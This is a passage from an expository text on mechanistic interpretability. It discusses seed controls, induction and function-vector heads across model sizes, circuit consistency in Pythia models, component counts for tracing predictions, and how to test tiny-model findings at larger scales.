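Dahiya and Blondin used one set of names to find the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy, and a second set gave the same checkpoint. With new names and new sentence templates, accuracy at that checkpoint was 34.2%. They also examined nine more training runs with a different seed, data order or set of initial weights. Accuracy fell below 50% in all nine, and the average minimum was 27.7%. That average uses the lowest point of each run, so it probably overstates the typical depth of the dip, but choosing the lowest points is unlikely to explain a dip of more than 20 points in run after run.

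They then used prompts separate from the final test to look for attention heads that caused the wrong preference. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages raised the correct name's score relative to the repeated name's by 0.18 to 0.80 logits in all four models tested.

An exhaustive task like Ootani's has no new queries to hold back, so the split has to be between seeds. A researcher could choose the step using ten seeds and measure accuracy at that step in ten others. If models reach the phase at different times, a fixed step or an average over seeds may miss it. Aligning the runs by something other than the score in question, such as their training loss, would then help.

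### What paired seeds and replications can rule out

Giving two training runs the same seed removes only some of the random variation between them. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) used a model with 11,856 parameters that learns modular arithmetic to study grokking, in which a model starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Changing only the number of processor threads changed whether the model generalised in 49 of 300 same-seed comparisons, and switching between a CPU and a GPU did so in 19 of 100. The number of threads can affect the order in which a computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors, which training can magnify.

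Neither change had a detectable effect on the overall success rate. But someone who ran a single seed both ways could easily have concluded that more threads help or that GPUs prevent grokking. Ootani had considered both conclusions before running more seeds. Paired comparisons therefore need many seeds and a fixed numerical environment. They also need a check on what the seed controls, because two designs can draw different quantities of random numbers during setup, and the parts they share may then start from different weights.

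Replication also can't expose an error that every experiment shares. The supposed advantage of a shared matrix appeared over 20 paired seeds, again when Ootani held out "shape of left" instead (6.2 points, p = 0.0001), and again in a world with three objects and 729 states (6.6 points). These results make chance an unlikely explanation, but all of the experiments added the state to every token, so they reproduced the same error. Moving the state to its own position was more informative because the advantage should have survived the move if sharing had been the cause. The small advantage of light mixing over separate tables had already disappeared in the three-object world, which Ootani later recognised as the first sign that the ranking was fragile.

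## What carries over to larger models

Researchers figured out how induction heads work in two-layer models, then found heads that behave the same way in models with billions of parameters. They didn't have to trace every path in the large models, because they knew what to look for. But a head can reappear in a larger model without contributing as much to its performance, and later experiments found this for one important use of induction heads.

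### Five inferences from a tiny model

A tiny model can support at least five kinds of inference, and each needs different evidence from outside the model:

| Inference | What the tiny model provides | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A mechanism is possible | A working example | A check that the larger design has the same parts |
| A mechanism is enough for a behaviour | A model that shows the behaviour with little else in it | A test of the mechanism alone on the larger model's version of the behaviour |
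| A general claim is false | A counterexample | Agreement that the claim covers such models |
| A quantity follows a law | A few measurements, and sometimes a derivation | Measurements at other sizes, including some that played no part in fitting the law |
| Large models work the same way | A hypothesis and a way to recognise the mechanism | Interventions in large models |

Findings that a tiny model can compute something carry over most easily. A deeper model of the same design can compute anything the shallower one can, because an added layer whose output matrices contain only zeros leaves the residual stream unchanged. A model of a different design may lack a part that the computation needs. For example, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a type of induction head that works by passing positions between heads, but their own models couldn't form it. Knowing what a model can compute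 also isn't enough to predict what it will learn. Gibson, Cui and Reddy's transformers could all represent several strategies, and the number of Markov chains in the training data determined which ones they learned.

Whether a mechanism is enough to produce a behaviour depends on how the researcher defines the behaviour. People use "in-context learning" for both continuing a repeated string of random tokens and translating a word after seeing ten example translations. An induction head is enough for the first, but that doesn't show it is enough for the second.

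Counterexamples from tiny models need the least further evidence to apply to larger ones. Wu and colleagues found that a set of causal interventions gave the expected results on a network for which the explanation being tested was false. Passing those interventions therefore doesn't prove an explanation, whatever the size of the model. A counterexample from a tiny model is weaker evidence against a claim about what *usually* happens in large models, since such a claim allows exceptions.

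A law found in tiny models can fail even when model size stays the same. Gibson, Cui and Reddy's law for how sequence length delays the induction head stopped holding when they switched to rotary encoding and the AdamW optimiser, both common in large models. It therefore makes sense to test a law under ordinary training conditions in small models, which take little compute to train, before testing it in larger ones.

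The last inference, that large models work the same way, is the one most people care about. It also has the longest experimental record.

### Induction heads from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, each from a single training run, and removed single attention heads more than 50,000 times. Their largest series of models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. Induction heads and the sharp early improvement in in-context learning appeared together at every size.

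The evidence was much stronger for the small models. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning as the researchers measured it. They had no such ablations for the full-size series, so they called the evidence for those models correlational. They argued partly from continuity, since none of their measurements showed a point between the small and large models where the mechanism changed. The alternative they found most compelling was that larger models have enough heads for other kinds of composition, which together might account for more of the improvement.

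The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about 0.4 nats in every model that had formed induction heads, from two-layer models up to those with 13 billion parameters. This consistency is weak evidence that the mechanism stayed the same, because larger models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which the difference doesn't measure. For example, if a small model's loss falls from 4.0 to 3.6 between the two positions and a large model's falls from 2.9 to 2.5, the difference is 0.4 for both, although the large model predicts much better at both positions.

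Olsson and colleagues also found heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One attended to the matching word in another language when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. These examples were hand-picked, so they make a broader role for induction heads plausible but don't measure its size. The translating head was also a poor copier, with a copying score of 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that mainly repeated text.

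Three years later, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) supplied the missing ablations, comparing induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head carries a compact signal for the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as "give the opposite". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over prompts for one task. They then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled example answers and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

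Few heads belong to both types. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% for both. But the two scores are correlated, and most function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so removing the strongest induction heads can also remove some heads that carry task signals. This seems to have happened in earlier ablations and in Yin and Steinhardt's own first attempt, where removing induction heads hurt accuracy on prompts with ten examples.

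They repeated the experiment but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two types mattered about equally.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers selected the heads. They chose function-vector heads for their effect on tasks of this general kind and induction heads for their attention on random text, which gave the function-vector heads an advantage. Testing the heads on tasks not used for selection reduces this advantage but probably doesn't remove it. But the selection method was the same at every model size, so it doesn't explain by itself why the gap widened as models grew.

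On the older measure, however, which is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' result therefore partly holds for the quantity they measured, but it doesn't extend to learning a task from examples, which is what most people mean by in-context learning.

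Induction heads may still help explain how training produces function-vector heads, which carry task signals. In the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and the researchers never saw a function-vector head turn into an induction head. They suggest that learning induction helps the model develop function-vector heads. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

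Architecture and training, as well as size, can shift the balance between induction heads and function-vector heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with a grown one, which gains layers during training, and a looped one, which runs some of its layers more than once. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more than removing induction heads. But the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the standard model did, and in those two models induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting tokens late in the text. An account of one large model may therefore not hold for another of similar size.

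### Circuits that keep their algorithm as models grow

The best evidence for transfer comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues' *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They followed circuits for several simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. They also measured behaviour, but not circuits, in models of up to 12 billion parameters.

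They used four tasks:

- naming the right one of two people, the task that Adhikari simplified
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- matching a verb to its subject

For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when every other connection carried signals from an altered prompt. To save computation, they ranked the connections with a gradient-based estimate instead of cutting each one.

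The models learned each task after a similar amount of text, whatever their size. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning, and on the names task the models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. Larger models had larger circuits, and individual heads sometimes lost their role during training and others took over. But on the names task, which the researchers analysed most closely, the overall algorithm stayed similar throughout training and across model sizes.

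This is good evidence that an algorithm can stay the same across a fortyfold increase in model size. However, Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even their small models could learn, and by the end of training every model except the weakest performed about equally well. When a small model already does a task well, there is little reason to expect a larger one to learn a different algorithm. All the models also belong to one family, so shared data and design may account for some of the similarity.

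A component can also reappear with the opposite effect. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a token the model is about to repeat. In the original GPT-2 circuit for the names task, they hurt performance because they lower the score of the right name. In the Pythia models, they help because they lower the score of the wrong name. Finding the same kind of head in a larger model therefore doesn't establish what it contributes there.

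The study's smallest model is also much larger than a tiny transformer. It has about 24 times as many parameters as the model whose 331 million connections Turner and colleagues scored.

### Eighteen models and a few dozen components

Even if large models use different mechanisms from tiny ones, it might still be possible to trace their predictions one at a time. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, reports that tracing a prediction takes surprisingly few components. The study covers six models that Oskin trained and twelve that other groups released, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A component is either one hidden unit in an MLP layer or one channel of an attention head (one number in the head's value vector). By this count, a model the size of GPT-2 small has 46,080 components.

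The small counts depend on keeping the sign of each contribution to the logit. Suppose ten components each add 1, 500 each add 0.1, and another 500 each subtract 0.1. The total is 10, and nine of the largest components account for 90% of it. If we ignore the signs, the total is 110, and reaching 90% of that takes 900 components. Across 115 predictions to which Oskin's main model gave a probability of at least 30%, the median count was 53 components with signs and 23,971 without.

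"A few dozen" describes that model better than the twelve from other groups, where the median ran from 31 to 330. Five of them are shown here:

| Model | Parameters | Components for 90%, with signs | Components for 90%, without signs | Removals needed to change the prediction | Components after tracing back all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 125 million | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 700 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 984 |
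| Gemma-3 | 1 billion | 208 | 66,695 | 22 | 3,224 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 8,602 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 11,114 |

The last column also includes the components that supply inputs to the others, traced back through the model. This larger set makes up between 1.1% and 3.4% of each of the twelve models. It contains more components in larger models, even though its share doesn't grow with size, and 11,114 components for one prediction is far too many to read.

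Also, the components that carry 90% of a logit often can't produce the prediction on their own. In a test on GPT-2, Oskin kept only these components, a median of 69, and set all the others at that position to zero. The model still predicted the same token in only half the cases, presumably because many of the kept components had lost their inputs. A search for sets that do preserve the prediction found a median of eight components in the main model and between two and sixteen in the others. Eight random components never preserved it in the main model.

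Those eight components only have to keep the same token ranked first, not reproduce its probability, and the rest of the model runs normally at all other positions. The search also requires the answer in advance. When Oskin started it from a different set of components, it often found a different solution, and a fifth of the pairs of solutions had no components in common.

These results support tracing individual predictions in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They don't show that a large model uses the mechanisms of a tiny one, because the study includes no model below 124 million parameters and doesn't match mechanisms between sizes. It also leaves out the Pythia models, whose attention and MLP layers work in parallel, so its counts can't be compared with the circuits that Tigges and colleagues found. Between 79% and 100% of the components in a model's working sets appeared in just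 one set, so explaining one prediction this way does little to explain the next.

### Limits of cost and limits of principle

Some obstacles to scaling up would disappear with enough computing power. Others would remain however much a researcher could spend.

Listing every path in a larger model takes too much computation. Even without the MLP layers, the number of paths grows from 531,441 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to about 4 × 10⁴⁸ in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, which is more than any computer will ever list. But many questions don't need the full list, since a researcher can remove all paths of a given length together or trace back from one prediction.

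MLP layers present both kinds of limit. Even with more computing power, there is no unique way to divide a nonlinear unit's output among its paths. Researchers can still explain an MLP layer, as Yip and colleagues did, but this takes a lot of work, which they can't avoid in larger models. In the eleven models where Oskin measured the split, MLP units made up 60% to 78% of the components that carry a prediction. Tigges and colleagues found that two of their four tasks depended mainly on MLP layers.

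When a model stores more features than its stream has dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable because the features' directions can't all be at right angles, but the amount of harm this does can vary. Sparse training can reduce interference, but it takes a lot of computation and doesn't help with a dense model that already exists. For an existing dense model, a researcher has to find a better set of units in which to describe it.

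Ablation requires more experiments when components are redundant, because the researcher has to test groups of components as well as single ones. In Oskin's main model, removing the top components lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their contributions, since other components made up the rest. If two sets with no components in common can each produce a prediction, no amount of testing will identify a single circuit for it, because there is more than one.

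Researchers can't trace a behaviour in a tiny model that doesn't have it. Yin and Steinhardt found very low function-vector scores in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and suggested that it may be too small for function-vector heads to emerge. A 3-million-parameter model would be even less likely to have them. A researcher can invent a simple task that resembles the missing behaviour, but then has to show that the two share more than a name. It is safer to study the smallest model that has the behaviour itself, even if that model is too large to trace completely.

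### The dispute over toy models

Some researchers argue that it is too early to debate how complete an explanation of a large model should be, because nobody can write a program by hand that uses language as even a weak model does. They want someone to fully understand one small language model first. Models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, are an obvious place to start, since some produce mostly grammatical English with only one or two layers and a few million parameters. A full explanation might consist of ordinary code and many lookup tables, and the length of those tables would show how much today's methods simplify.

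Very small models of this kind may be too weak to be interesting. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters writes stories that keep the same name or topic but don't connect well from one sentence to the next. Common word sequences and memorised phrases might account for most of its output. A two-layer model writes more coherent stories, and a model with three or four layers might be the first worth explaining. But its extra layers would bring back much of the growth in paths that people use one-layer models to avoid.

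A harder objection is that the explanation of a tiny model might turn out to be a huge collection of unrelated rules of thumb. Defenders of this work reply that large models may be like that too, which would be worth knowing. But then the rules found in one model would be of little use for another, and only the methods for finding them would carry over.

Sceptics doubt that even the methods have passed a serious test. Researchers choose toy tasks that suit their tools and often know the answer before they start. A method that recovers a known algorithm from a tiny model may be useless for finding an unknown fault in a real system. They think researchers should test interpretability against simpler ways of finding and fixing faults, on models that people use.

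This criticism overlooks that researchers who already know the answer can tell when a method fails. Ootani could withdraw a wrong explanation because the worlds were simple enough to check. Researchers have also applied some of the methods to larger models. Kamath and colleagues expanded attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku much as Elhage and colleagues had in two-layer models.

The sceptics have a stronger case when the claim is about what large models do. Induction heads were the best-supported mechanism found in tiny transformers, but their importance for learning from examples turned out to depend on model size. A complete account of a TinyStories model would show that current methods can explain some language model, but its relevance to a larger model would remain a hypothesis until someone tested it there.

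### Testing a prediction at ten and a hundred times the size

A researcher can test whether a mechanism found in a tiny model also exists in larger ones by finding the component and measuring what it does, without tracing every path. The researcher has to make the prediction before searching, because large models have so many components that a search without one will almost always find something similar.

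1. Write down a signature with a number and a result that would count as failure. An example is "removing the top 2% of induction heads lowers accuracy at least twice as much as removing random heads from the same layers".
2. Write down what a rival explanation predicts, and choose a measurement on which the two differ. For heads with correlated roles, remove each type while keeping the other.
3. Fix the rule for recognising the component, using data that play no part in the final test. Decide whether to remove a fixed number or a fixed share. In the Pythia models, 2% of the heads means one head at 70 million parameters and about 20 at 6.9 billion.
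4. Measure the signature in the small model over several seeds, to learn how much it varies without any change in size.
5. Test a model ten times as large, trained on the same data. Compare the two after the same number of training tokens as well as at the end. Remove the candidate components together as well as singly, in case they can replace each other.
6. Repeat the test at a hundred times the size without adjusting anything. If the rule needs a new threshold to work, treat it as a new claim and test it on another model.

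Yin and Steinhardt's results show how much the starting size matters. Someone who began with the 70-million-parameter Pythia model could have predicted that induction heads matter more than random heads for learning from examples. Testing this on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, about a hundred times the size, would have refuted it. The same hundredfold increase from 3 million parameters would have reached only 300 million, where the prediction might well have held. A successful test supports the claim up to the largest size tested, and much more weakly beyond it.

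Showing that an effect follows a scaling law requires a stricter test than showing that a mechanism persists in larger models. Suppose removing a head raises the loss by 0.40 nats at 3 million parameters and 0.20 at 30 million. If the effect halves with each tenfold increase in parameters, it should be 0.10 at 300 million. A result of 0.19 would refute that law, even though the head still matters. A result of 0.10 would be one successful prediction, but the researcher would need more sizes and seeds to rule out other curves through the same three points.

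If the signature disappears between two model sizes, the researcher can train models of intermediate size to find out where. The smallest model in which the old mechanism no longer explains the behaviour is the best one to study next, because finding whatever replaced it takes the least work there.
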